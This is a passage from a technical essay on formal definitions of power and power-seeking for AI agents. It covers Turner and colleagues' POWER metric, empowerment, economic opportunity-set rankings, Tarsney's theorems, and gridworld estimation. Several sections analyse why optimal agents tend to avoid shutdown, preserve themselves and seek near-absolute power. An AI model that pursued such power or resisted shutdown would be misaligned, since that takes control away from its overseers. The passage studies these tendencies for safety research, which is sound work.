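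Now take any distribution D that gives lower left more POWER than lower right, and let D′ be the distribution with the rewards swapped. The proof compares four numbers:

1. Under D′, an agent at lower right can copy whatever an agent at lower left does under D, and collect the same rewards. So the POWER of lower right under D′ is at least that of lower left under D.
2. Swapping twice restores the original rewards. By the same reasoning, the POWER of lower right under D is at least that of lower left under D′.
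3. By assumption, lower left has more POWER than lower right under D.

Put in order, these give

lower left under D′ ≤ lower right under D < lower left under D ≤ lower right under D′

and so lower right wins under D′. Take a reward of 1 at upper left and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.5. Lower left has a POWER of 0.667 and lower right has 0. After the swap the reward is at upper right, lower left has 0 and lower right has 1. Every distribution that favours lower left has a partner of this kind, and no two of them share a partner, since undoing the swap leads back to only one distribution. Those that favour lower left can therefore never be in the majority.

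The argument covers every bounded distribution, but "most" is weaker here than in ordinary use because a tie satisfies it, as in the first row of the table. The claim also compares only two states at a time. Turner and colleagues note that the members of the orbit that rank the terminal state below lower left may not be the ones that rank lower left below lower right, so it doesn't follow that most distributions agree with the full ranking of the three states.

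The count also gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Designers don't assign rewards to states at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others to be the reward function someone specifies. The count still shows that a person who thinks the terminal state is the more powerful position has to rely on information about the agent's goals, because the structure of the environment alone is evidence against that view.

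The copy has to be exact, which is a practical limitation. If the left-hand side had one extra state before its loop, the swap might no longer work. The condition is easier to meet at γ = 1, because only the long-run patterns matter, not the route to them. It is then enough that the cycles the agent could settle into from one state include a copy of those available from the other.

### Splitting one state into ten

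Reassigning rewards treats every state as one unit, so both POWER and the vote depend on what counts as a state. Suppose an agent can choose among k end states and then stay in the one it picks. With uniform IID rewards, its POWER is k/(k+1) at any discount rate. With a single end state, it is 0.5. If someone describes that end state more finely, as ten states that differ in some trivial respect, POWER rises to 10/11, or 0.909, even though nothing in the world has changed. With a million states, it would be 0.999999.

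*MDPs are not subjective*, an essay by Turner, addresses this objection. One version is that a state might really be a million different states that look alike to us, in which case optimal policies would tend to head for it. Another is that we could describe the environment so that the moves form a tree with the same number of branches everywhere. The tree below each state would then look the same, so all states would have equal power.

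Turner writes that he used to accept the objection but now thinks it is wrong. He argues that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics together determine the MDP. An agent that plays Pac-Man has particular inputs and moves, and the game responds to those moves in a particular way, so anyone who wants to add a million states has to say where in the agent or the game they are.

A finer description raises POWER only under two conditions, which makes the reply stronger than it may look. First, the agent must be able to choose among the new states. If chance decides which of the ten it lands in, it gets an average of the ten rewards instead of the largest, and its POWER stays at 0.5. Second, the ten rewards must be independent of each other. If every goal under consideration gives all ten states the same reward, the largest is still a single draw, and POWER again stays at 0.5. Shutdown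 usually fails the first condition, because a machine that is off can't choose which of its countless possible physical states to be in.

The problem doesn't go away altogether. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of Pac-Man. If the game ends with a screen that shows the score, an agent can bring about many different end screens by staying alive, so far-sighted agents will tend to avoid an early death. If every game ends with the same "game over" screen, that argument fails. Turner agreed that agents that maximise their long-run average reward then don't necessarily tend to stay alive, and described this as simply a fact about the environment's structure. He also agreed that such agents would then be a poor model of what to expect, and suggested looking at agents that care a great deal about the future but still discount it.

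Few players would say that the design of the last screen affects how much power they have in the game. Turner's reply does mean that the theorist can't choose the answer for a given agent and task. But POWER would differ between two agents built for the same game if only one of them could see the score. That may be right for predicting what each agent will do, but it is less satisfactory for measuring how powerful a position is regardless of who occupies it.

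The independence of the rewards raises a similar question about goals. Filan gave the example of the air in a room, where one could define random goals over the position of each molecule or over temperature and pressure. Only the latter resemble anything people care about. Turner, discussing a related method for limiting side effects, preferred neither. He thought random goals should have the same format as a useful objective for the agent, which might divide the world into objects. This advice is sensible, but following it requires human judgement, and part of the measure's appeal was that it seemed to require none.

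### The lottery ticket

Optimal value assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Someone choosing from a rack of lottery tickets has an available policy that picks the winning ticket, but as Turner and colleagues point out, it seems wrong to say that this gives the person the power to win with high probability.

POWER can overstate what an agent can achieve because it uses optimal policies, which may depend on facts the agent doesn't know. If a lottery machine draws the winning numbers after the tickets are sold, the transition function includes the odds, no policy wins reliably, and POWER gives a sensible answer. But if the winning ticket is already in the rack, an optimal policy takes it, even when the buyer has no way to tell which ticket it is.

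Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with an environment in which an agent has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions in every state. At the start, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, another action to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, because the right has three end states and the left has two. Yet an agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the two end states that can each be reached by only one action.

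To deal with such cases, they define suboptimal POWER. It requires a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, roughly the best one the agent knows of for that goal. The measure then uses the value of this policy where POWER uses optimal value:

suboptimal POWER(s) = E[(1−γ) × value of pol's policy from the next state]

If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER. They go through three stages of learning, with γ = 1. At first the agent knows nothing and acts at random whatever its goal. It then learns everything except the two rare actions. In the end it knows the environment completely. With uniform IID rewards the scores are:

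| What the agent knows | Start | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All but the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

In the middle row, the left-hand state has the higher score, as it should for an agent that can't find the rare actions. In the last row, the order is reversed. Another attractive feature, shown in the column for the start, is that the agent gains power by learning, without moving, whereas ordinary POWER depends only on its position.

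Suboptimal POWER also helps explain how people can gain power as they grow up, even though their decisions close off some careers. An infant has almost every career open but can't carry out a plan for any of them, so its suboptimal POWER is low. A person's suboptimal POWER rises for as long as they learn faster than their options disappear. A measure that counts only open futures would instead show people losing power as they get older.

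The price is that someone has to specify pol. Ordinary POWER needs a model of the environment, a distribution of goals and a discount rate. Suboptimal POWER also needs a model of the agent's competence at every one of those goals, which for a trained system is hard to obtain. The definition has stayed in an appendix, both in the paper and in Turner's dissertation. (In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal policies in another way, by studying the tendencies of a broad range of decision procedures.)

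### The buyer who ties his own hands

The seller of a used car would accept $5,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $10,000. The buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, in a way that he can't reverse and the seller can verify. The seller's best response is to sell at $5,000. It looks as if the buyer has gained power by giving up options, which is a problem for any measure of power based on options.

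Suppose, for example, that the buyer has $10,000 and that without a commitment he and the seller would settle on $7,500. A buyer who can commit himself has three possible outcomes: no car and $10,000, the car and $2,500, or the car and $5,000. If each outcome is an end state with a uniform IID reward, his POWER as a far-sighted agent is 3/4. Making the commitment removes the outcome with $2,500 and lowers his POWER to 2/3. A buyer who cannot commit himself also has two outcomes, so his POWER is 2/3 as well.

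On this account, the ability to make a binding commitment is a source of power, and using it gives up some power. This fits the dispositional view rather well, because a person who can bind himself has an option that others lack, even before he acts. The general inequality for one-way moves also implies that a far-sighted buyer can gain at most a little POWER when he commits, however the outcomes branch, because his POWER already included the value of the bargain he could get by committing.

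The simple model doesn't capture that having $5,000 is better than having $2,500, because IID rewards make each outcome equally likely to be the better one. The difference appears only if the model also includes what the money can buy. The larger sum then leads to more end states, so the committed buyer ranks above the one who can't commit.

The more serious gap is that the seller's response to the commitment is a fixed transition in this model. If he has already bound himself to accept no less than $10,000, the buyer's commitment produces no sale. Turner accepted the general point on AXRP when he discussed how each of two chess players' power to win depends on the other's policy. A single-agent measure can take the other person's policy as given, but it can't determine who has the stronger position when two people are both trying to commit first.

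### The agent with only one goal

A machine built to produce paperclips could be superhuman at that and useless at anything else. We would ordinarily call it extremely powerful. Why should it matter how well it would do at goals it doesn't have and would never pursue?

Different versions of the measure give very different answers. Suppose the machine could bring about any of ten end states from its current position. Its ordinary POWER is 0.909, because the measure uses the best policy for each goal, whether or not the machine would ever follow it. This score agrees with the everyday judgment of the machine's power, but it doesn't depend on the machine's abilities, so a much less capable machine in the same position would score the same.

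Suboptimal POWER gives the right answer for the lottery ticket, but taking the machine's nature into account makes the result for the machine worse. If the machine makes paperclips regardless of the reward function, pol returns the same policy for every goal. With IID rewards, the average over goals is then 0.5, so the measure wrongly gives the machine the same power as one that is switched off.

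A defender of the measure could put all the probability on the machine's actual reward function. The definition allows this, and the orbit results still apply because they hold for every bounded distribution. But POWER would then measure how well the machine can achieve its goal, so an easy goal would give a high score. If the machine can reach its favourite end state, and only that state has a reward of 1, its POWER is 1. A machine that wanted only to stay switched off would also score 1 in the terminal state.

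The better defence specifies whose uncertainty the average represents. One reason Turner and colleagues give for the distribution is that people may have to reason about future agents without knowing exactly which reward function those agents will optimise. For that purpose, it makes sense to ask what a position is worth across many goals. Once the goal is certain, the average describes what the position would be worth to some other agent that took the machine's place. It doesn't describe what the paperclip machine will do or how much it will leave for anyone else, which is what people usually mean when they call such a machine powerful.

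## Other formal definitions of power and optionality

POWER requires a distribution over goals, and no single distribution suits every purpose. Researchers in other fields have tried to measure how much an agent can do while assuming less about what it wants. Some computer scientists interested in animals and robots left goals out. Economists counted a person's options, or averaged over tastes the person might turn out to have. More recently, a philosopher compared sets of options without counting or averaging.

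### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed that an agent without a particular task should look for positions that give it more options, as more money does for a person, higher rank for a chimpanzee and more legal moves for an Othello player. They called the quantity to be maximised empowerment and defined it with information theory.

The definition treats acting as a way of sending a message. The agent carries out a sequence of n actions and then reads its sensors. The more the final reading reveals about which actions the agent took, the more difference those actions made. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

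I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the final reading S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions A. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the largest value that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

Eₙ(s) = max over p of I(A; S)

where p is a probability distribution over sequences of n actions that start in s. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to readings. The agent need not choose its actions according to the best p, so empowerment, like POWER, measures what an agent could do.

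The formula simplifies when every action has only one possible outcome, as *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows. The actions then determine the reading, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S). H(S) is largest when all the readings the agent can bring about are equally likely. If there are N of them, the empowerment is log₂ N.

Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment for an infinite square grid, in which the agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step (5 cells) and 3.70 bits for two (13 cells). Five steps allow 3,125 different sequences of actions, but sequences that end in the same cell count only once, so the 61 reachable cells give an empowerment of 5.93 bits.

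They then add a box. If the box is immovable, it blocks some routes, and five-step empowerment falls slightly near it, to a minimum of 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now controls both its own position and the box's. But if the sensor doesn't register where the box is, being able to push it doesn't increase empowerment.

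In the 3×3 grid discussed earlier, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits in the centre, 2 in the middle of a side and 1.58 in a corner, which ranks the cells in the same order as their average values. Over four or more steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so all nine cells have an empowerment of 3.17 bits. The differences in POWER between the cells also shrink to zero as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

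Empowerment is zero when all actions lead to the same sensor reading. It is therefore zero at every horizon in a terminal state, and Salge and colleagues equate a complete loss of empowerment with death.

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues discuss empowerment in an appendix and argue that it gives the wrong answer in some simple environments. They first object that someone has to choose the horizon n, which is unrelated to the agent's discount rate. The objection is fair, but POWER also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the earlier choice between a state with two end states next to it and a state with three end states behind a one-step corridor, the ranking by POWER changes at γ = 2/3, and the ranking by empowerment changes between n = 1 and n = 2. The difference is that the discount rate gives some weight to every future step, whereas n-step empowerment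 concerns only the moment n steps ahead.

Because of this, empowerment can oscillate forever as the number of steps n grows. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two rooms, and each room leads only back to the hall. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be back in the hall, so its empowerment is zero. The agent therefore has no well-defined long-run empowerment, but its POWER with uniform IID rewards converges to 0.583 as γ approaches 1.

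Empowerment can also miss control over which states an agent passes through. Suppose an agent walks through a left or right corridor and ends up in a left or right room, where it stays. In one building, each corridor leads only to the room on its own side. In another, each corridor leads to both rooms. In both buildings the agent has two possible positions after any number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But in the second building it can choose the corridor and the room independently. If the left corridor and the right room both have rewards, only an agent in the second building can collect both. With uniform IID rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second.

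The same thing happens in the eight-state environment. An agent at lower left can time its moves to be in either left-hand state after any number of steps, and an agent at lower right can do the same with the right-hand states, so both states have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. The missing loop at upper left lowers POWER but does not affect empowerment.

Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adjusted to handle their cases. They suggest measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories, produced by policies that always take the same action in the same state. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already noted a similar option, which is to replace the final sensor reading with the entire sequence of readings.

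Either version gives lower right a higher value than lower left. The agent at lower right can produce 1,024 sequences of ten readings, which is 10 bits. At lower left it can't be in the upper state twice in a row, so only 144 sequences are possible, which is 7.17 bits. The number of bits grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, as average optimal value does when γ approaches 1. Dividing by the number of steps would keep it finite. With fixed policies, lower right has three patterns of movement (1.58 bits) and lower left has two (1 bit).

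One of the three patterns at lower right is the dominated plan of alternating between the two states. The repaired measure still counts this plan, because identifying an option as dominated requires comparing it with others under different rewards. The cases in the appendix are therefore evidence against using a single final reading more than against information theory. Turner and colleagues say they keep POWER because it is already stated in terms of optimal value, which is the usual measure in MDPs.

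Noise also affects empowerment and POWER differently. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, each of which permanently lights its own lamp. Its empowerment is 1 bit and its POWER is 0.667. If the wrong lamp comes on one time in ten, empowerment falls by almost half, to 0.53 bits, but POWER falls only to 0.633. This noise makes the lamps a poor way to send messages, but an agent that prefers one lamp still gets it nine times in ten, so it loses little reward.

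Most work on empowerment also assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose an agent is placed at random in one of two rooms. In one, the left door leads to A and the right door to B, and in the other the doors are swapped. If the agent has to choose a door before seeing the room, it reaches A half the time whichever door it chooses, so its two-step empowerment is zero. If it can see the room first, it can choose to reach either A or B. POWER includes this ability because a policy can respond to the current state. Salge and colleagues discuss a version of empowerment that allows such feedback, though they expected it to make little difference in most cases.

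### What empowerment gains by leaving out goals

Empowerment's main advantage over POWER is that it requires no reward distribution, so nobody has to decide whether goals are about molecules or temperatures, or how likely each goal is. Salge and colleagues also stress that empowerment is local, meaning an agent can compute it from a model of its own surroundings, and that it stays comparable if the agent's body changes.

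However, choosing a sensor brings back some of what the definition leaves out. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is a different action from turning it with the right. The two are the same if the sensor registers only which page is showing, but if it also registers the hands, they are different and the reader has more empowerment.

Suppose a prisoner has a toy combination lock with three dials, which he can set in 1,000 ways. His empowerment is almost 10 bits, while a free person who can travel to any of 500 towns has only about 9. POWER also ranks the prisoner higher if every setting of the lock has its own independent reward. But hardly anyone cares how a toy lock is set, so the reward distribution can give all the settings the same reward. To correct the ranking with empowerment, one would have to choose a sensor that ignores the lock, and the reason for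 that choice would again be that hardly anyone cares how the lock is set.

Empowerment and POWER also have different purposes. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as something for an agent to maximise. Salge and colleagues warn that such an agent will not seek out a state with low empowerment, even if its designer wants it to reach that state. POWER describes states, and Turner and colleagues ask whether agents that are maximising something else will tend to move towards states where it is high. An agent built to maximise empowerment keeps its options open, but that is not evidence about whether agents with other goals will.

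### Counting options

Economists arrived at a similar count while studying welfare. In standard welfare economics, the value of a set of options is the value of the best one. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. On the standard view, she is equally well off whether she chooses engineering from a long list of occupations or it is the only occupation open to her. Economists who think the range of options also matters need another way to compare these sets, which they call opportunity sets.

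Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

1. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.

They proved that ranking sets by their number of options is the only way to satisfy all three axioms. Foster gives a short proof. By the third axiom, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom, so by the first, {a, b} and {c, b} do too. Similarly, {b} and {d} offer equal freedom, and adding c to both shows that {c, b} and {c, d} do too. Hence {a, b} and {c, d} offer equal freedom, and repeating the step shows that the same holds for any two sets of the same size. The first two axioms together imply that every extra option adds freedom,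 so a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable sensor readings, so it gives the same ranking as counting options if one treats those readings as the options. One can therefore also use the axioms to test whether one agrees with empowerment in such environments.

Foster shows that the third axiom is the main reason the rankings count options. He weakens the second axiom to require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, and keeps only the half of the first that concerns adding options. The remaining rankings all count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. He thinks this is reasonable for someone who knows only how many options there are. Counting is hard to defend if one knows what the person prefers, because it assigns equal freedom to someone who can only take a dream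 job and someone who can only go to prison.

When rewards are IID, POWER also gives every state without a choice the same value, the average reward. When an agent chooses among end states, POWER agrees with a count of those states, since each additional one raises it. This agreement no longer holds if the distribution tends to give some states higher rewards than others.

The value of a set of options also depends on who chooses from it. Foster points out that if an option is picked at random, adding one worse than average makes the person worse off, and if an enemy picks, extra options can only hurt. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, therefore treat opportunity sets separately from choice under complete uncertainty.

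### Flexibility and future tastes

One reason for Jill to value the option of teaching is that she may not know whether she will choose engineering. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and one option from it later. He assumed that they like a set at least as much as any of its subsets, but allowed them to like the union of two sets strictly better than either one. Someone who is sure of her tastes would never do that, because the best option in the union is already in one of the two sets. Kreps showed that people with such preferences can be modeled as uncertain about their future tastes.

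The value of a set A is then a sum over those tastes. For each taste, one takes the best option in the set and weights it by the probability of that taste:

value of A = p₁ × (best u₁ in A) + p₂ × (best u₂ in A) + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the utility functions she might turn out to have. Foster credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with using this formula, with explicit probabilities, as a measure of freedom.

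One of Foster's examples is about Kamala, who likes Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and no fights, and on others the reverse. Her utilities for three films are as follows.

| Film | On a dance night | On a fight night |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fights | −3 | 3 |

If both moods are equally likely, each film on its own is worth 0. The dance and balanced films together are worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so the balanced film adds 2.5 to the dance film. The dance and fight films together are worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4, and the balanced film adds nothing to them because she would never pick it. Counting the options would miss this difference, because each film would add the same amount to every set.

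Average optimal value, and hence POWER, has this form. The options are the visit distributions available from a state, and the possible tastes are the reward functions. The plan of alternating between the two right-hand states plays the part of the balanced film. It is on the list, but removing it would leave the state's POWER unchanged. (*Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* gives axioms for maximising this kind of average when chance determines which set a person gets. That resembles an action with uncertain results.)

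In an average over tastes, doubling all the utilities of one taste has the same effect on the sum as doubling its probability. POWER has the same weakness. Multiplying every reward in one reward function by ten doesn't change how an agent with that goal behaves, but it makes the goal count ten times as much in the average. POWER therefore depends on how one scales different goals against each other, which observing the agents' behaviour cannot determine.

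Kreps's result depends on uncertainty about one's own future preferences, so it doesn't show why an agent with a fixed reward function would seek POWER. Kamala has a reason to keep both films available because she doesn't yet know what she will want. If her preferences were already fixed and known to her, options that served only other goals would be worth nothing to her.

One can avoid choosing weights by ranking set A above set B only if A is at least as good under every possible taste and better under some. Foster calls this effective freedom. It ranks a choice between the dance film and the fight film above the balanced film alone, but it can't compare the dance film with the fight film. As the range of possible tastes widens, it can compare fewer pairs of sets. If tastes can order the options in any way, it ranks one set above another only when the first contains every option in the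 second and at least one more.

### Comparing sets of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) develops a definition of this cautious kind for AI agents. Tarsney thinks earlier theorems, including those of Turner and colleagues, assume too much about goals because they require an agent's goal to be a discounted sum of rewards. His agents face a finite decision tree, with points where they choose, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes at the ends of the branches. An agent has a utility for each outcome and maximises its expected utility.

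A strategy for the tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent's position therefore determines which lotteries it can produce, including those it can produce by choosing at random between strategies. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries.

He makes three assumptions about the agent's unknown goal: swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities needn't be uniform or independent. He then proves what an agent with such a random goal will do when choosing between positions t and t′.

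| t has more power than t′ if … | The agent chooses t … |
|---|---|
| t offers every lottery that t′ offers, and others besides | more often than t′ |
| the lotteries of t′ all lie strictly inside the set that t offers | with probability 1 |
| t offers every lottery of t′ after a relabelling of the outcomes, and others besides | at least as often as t′ |
| the relabelled lotteries of t′ all lie strictly inside the set that t offers | more often than t′ |

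"Strictly inside" means that the agent can shift a little probability between any two outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes, and t′ gives each a probability of 1/3. At t the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. Unless the agent is indifferent between all three, it can do better at t than at t′ by making its favourite outcome more likely.

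In the third row, a tie is possible. Suppose one action gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A second action lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and the other with (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first action's lottery into one of the second action's two, so the second action gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first action, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. These preferences are equally likely, so the two actions are equally likely to be optimal.

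Gallow has objected that if power just means the ability to pursue one's ends, then power is trivially useful and the result is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his relations also show when agents will give something up to gain power. In the example with three equal chances, suppose that moving from t′ to t carries a risk p of the worst outcome. An agent that values only one outcome accepts the move if p is below 1/3, and an agent that wants only to avoid one outcome accepts it if p is below 1/9.

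He also argues that several familiar instrumental goals are cases of power in his sense. An agent that survives can do nothing and so obtain the lottery that would have followed its destruction, so its set of available lotteries includes that one. An agent that gets free information can ignore it and so keeps every lottery it had. If more money or computing power helped with every possible end, an agent that gained it would keep every lottery it had and add new ones.

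Tarsney admits that these arguments involve idealisation, and the survival argument depends heavily on how one describes outcomes. If an outcome includes whether the agent was destroyed, then a surviving agent can't obtain the lottery that follows destruction, and inclusion fails. If outcomes are complete histories, two different actions never lead to the same outcome. That leaves only the comparisons that allow relabelling, which give weaker predictions.

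### Why many positions remain unranked

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no refinement can fully fix this, because any ranking that covers every pair of positions will sometimes fail to predict what agents with random goals choose.

His proof uses two kinds of control over a lottery. For example, with four outcomes, the agent at one position can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. At another position, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

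| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | Eliminate one | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome 0, the rest 1 ("easy to please") | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome 1, the rest 0 ("hard to please") | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Uniform and independent (average) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants to bring about the one good outcome. Both kinds of goal treat the four outcomes symmetrically, so we can't use symmetry to choose between the positions. Distributions that satisfy all three of Tarsney's assumptions can come arbitrarily close to either kind. The orbit comparison of Turner and colleagues also fails here, because reassigning the utilities to different outcomes never turns a goal of one kind into the other.

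An average such as POWER gives a number for every position, but in cases like this the number depends on the choice of distribution. With uniform utilities, elimination scores higher when there are three outcomes, the two positions tie when there are four, and raising one outcome scores higher when there are five. A claim that one position has more power than the other therefore rests partly on an assumption about how many outcomes the agent is likely to find acceptable.

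Tarsney concludes that the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal contains some truth but may predict little. An exception is absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any expected utility maximiser, just as no state can have more POWER than one from which the agent can immediately reach any state and stay there. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, a position close to absolute power is nearly as attractive.

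The prediction is therefore stronger for an AI system with a good chance of near-absolute power than for one in a world of many competing agents. Among many competitors, seeking power is risky and may rule out things the agent wants, such as a quiet life. Even an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power may decline to seek it if it already expects a very good result or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney leaves open how likely agents are to seek power when their chance of success is small, because answering that requires a more specific distribution of goals.

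Absolute power in this sense also doesn't imply that anyone else is powerless. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with any suggestion. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings because the others would go along. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

### The definitions side by side

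The last two columns of the table compare states in the eight-state environment. The comparisons use uniform IID rewards for POWER and the expected best option. For the other three measures, the observation, option or outcome is the agent's position after a fixed number of steps.

| Definition | What one must specify besides the environment | Do goals enter? | Does it rank all states? | Lower right or terminal state? | Lower right or lower left? |
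|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Discount rate, distribution of reward functions | Yes, as an average | Yes | Lower right | Lower right |
| Empowerment | Sensor, horizon | No | Yes, at a given horizon | Lower right | Tie |
| Number of options | What counts as one option | No | Yes | Lower right | Tie (lower right if the options are patterns of movement) |
| Expected best option | Options, possible tastes and their weights | Yes, as an average | Yes | Lower right | Lower right, if the options are visit distributions |
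| Sets of lotteries | What counts as an outcome | Only through general assumptions such as symmetry | No | Lower right, after relabelling | Tie, after relabelling |

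## Estimating the measures

So far, every value of POWER has come from a formula short enough to work out by hand. Larger environments need a computer, and the resulting estimates contain errors.

Turner describes an exact method. For each undominated visit distribution, one finds the region of reward functions for which it is optimal and integrates its value over that region. The regions have as many dimensions as the environment has states, so the method soon becomes impractical as states are added. A shortcut works when the agent chooses between branches whose rewards are independent of each other. The best result overall is below v only if the best result in every branch is below v, so one can multiply the branches' probabilities. In the eight-state environment, with γ close to 1, these probabilities are v² for the right-hand side, v for the terminal state, and a slightly longer expression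 for the left-hand side. Their product gives the start state a POWER of 0.808. The shortcut fails in a grid because the routes to different cells run through the same cells.

### Sampling reward functions

The direct alternative is Monte Carlo estimation, which averages over a random sample of reward functions:

1. Draw a reward function R from the distribution D.
2. Find the optimal value of every state under R by value iteration. Start with V(s) = 0 everywhere. Then repeatedly replace each V(s) with R(s) plus γ times the largest expected V of the next state that any action offers, until the values stop changing.
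3. For every state, subtract R(s) from V(s) and multiply by (1−γ)/γ.
4. Repeat for n reward functions and average the n results for each state.

Suppose the first draw gives a reward of 0.3 at lower right and 0.8 at upper right, with γ = 0.9. Value iteration gives the lower right state a value of 7.5, and step 3 converts this to 0.8, the reward the agent collects on every later step. Another draw might give 0.4. Over many draws, the average approaches the exact POWER of 2/3.

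Value iteration is also an approximation. After k rounds, V(s) includes only the first k rewards, so if rewards are between 0 and 1, stopping there lowers the estimate of POWER by at most γᵏ⁻¹. Bringing this error below 0.001 takes 67 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 689 at γ = 0.99. For a fixed discount rate below 1, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, and Turner concludes that sampling approximates POWER efficiently.

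### POWER in a maze

Gladstone AI released POWERplay, an open-source toolkit for estimating POWER, in October 2022. It includes code that reproduces the figures from the company's experiments. In the single-agent experiments, co-founder Edouard Harris mapped POWER in gridworlds where the agent can stay put or move to an adjacent open cell. He used uniform IID rewards and value iteration.

On a 3×3 grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. In a maze with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. All junctions had roughly the same POWER, wherever they were. At γ = 0.01 the next step has 99% of the weight, so POWER depends almost entirely on k, the number of cells the agent can be in one step later. It is close to the average of the largest of k uniform draws, which is k/(k+1). Since k is two at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a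 three-way junction, this gives about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8.

With γ = 0.99, POWER was highest at a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compared two junctions with three exits each. The agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right corner from the first junction, but it can reach any cell from the second in at most 7. The two have about equal POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the second has more for the far-sighted one. The highest POWER also moved from local junctions to central cells in an irregular grid of 220 cells when γ rose from 0.1 to 0.99.

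The heat maps can make this shift look larger than it is, because each map's colours run from its own lowest value to its highest. By the smoothness result for reversible moves, the POWER of two cells ten steps apart can differ by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99. The far-sighted agent's POWER is "concentrated" in that few cells are near the top of its scale, but the bottom may be only slightly lower. The maps also follow entirely from the definition of POWER and the maze's floor plan, so they show that POWER agrees with intuition about good positions, but they aren't evidence that agents move towards those positions.

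### How many reward functions are enough

Turner bounds the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate for a given state is wrong by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(40)/(2ε²)

so an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence needs about 18,400 reward functions. To guarantee this for all 220 cells of the large grid at once, one would need about 45,400.

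Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, and most states need fewer samples. For the lower right state, each sample is the larger of two uniform draws, which has a standard deviation of 0.236. Under the usual normal approximation, about 2,100 reward functions are enough for the same precision.

At γ = 0.99, however, an error of 0.01 is too large for ranking neighbouring cells. The smoothness result limits the difference in their POWER to 0.01, and the actual difference can be much smaller. In the 3×3 grid, the POWER of the centre cell exceeds that of the middle cell on a side by only about 0.0012. Reducing the error for a single cell to 0.001 would take about 1.84 million reward functions.

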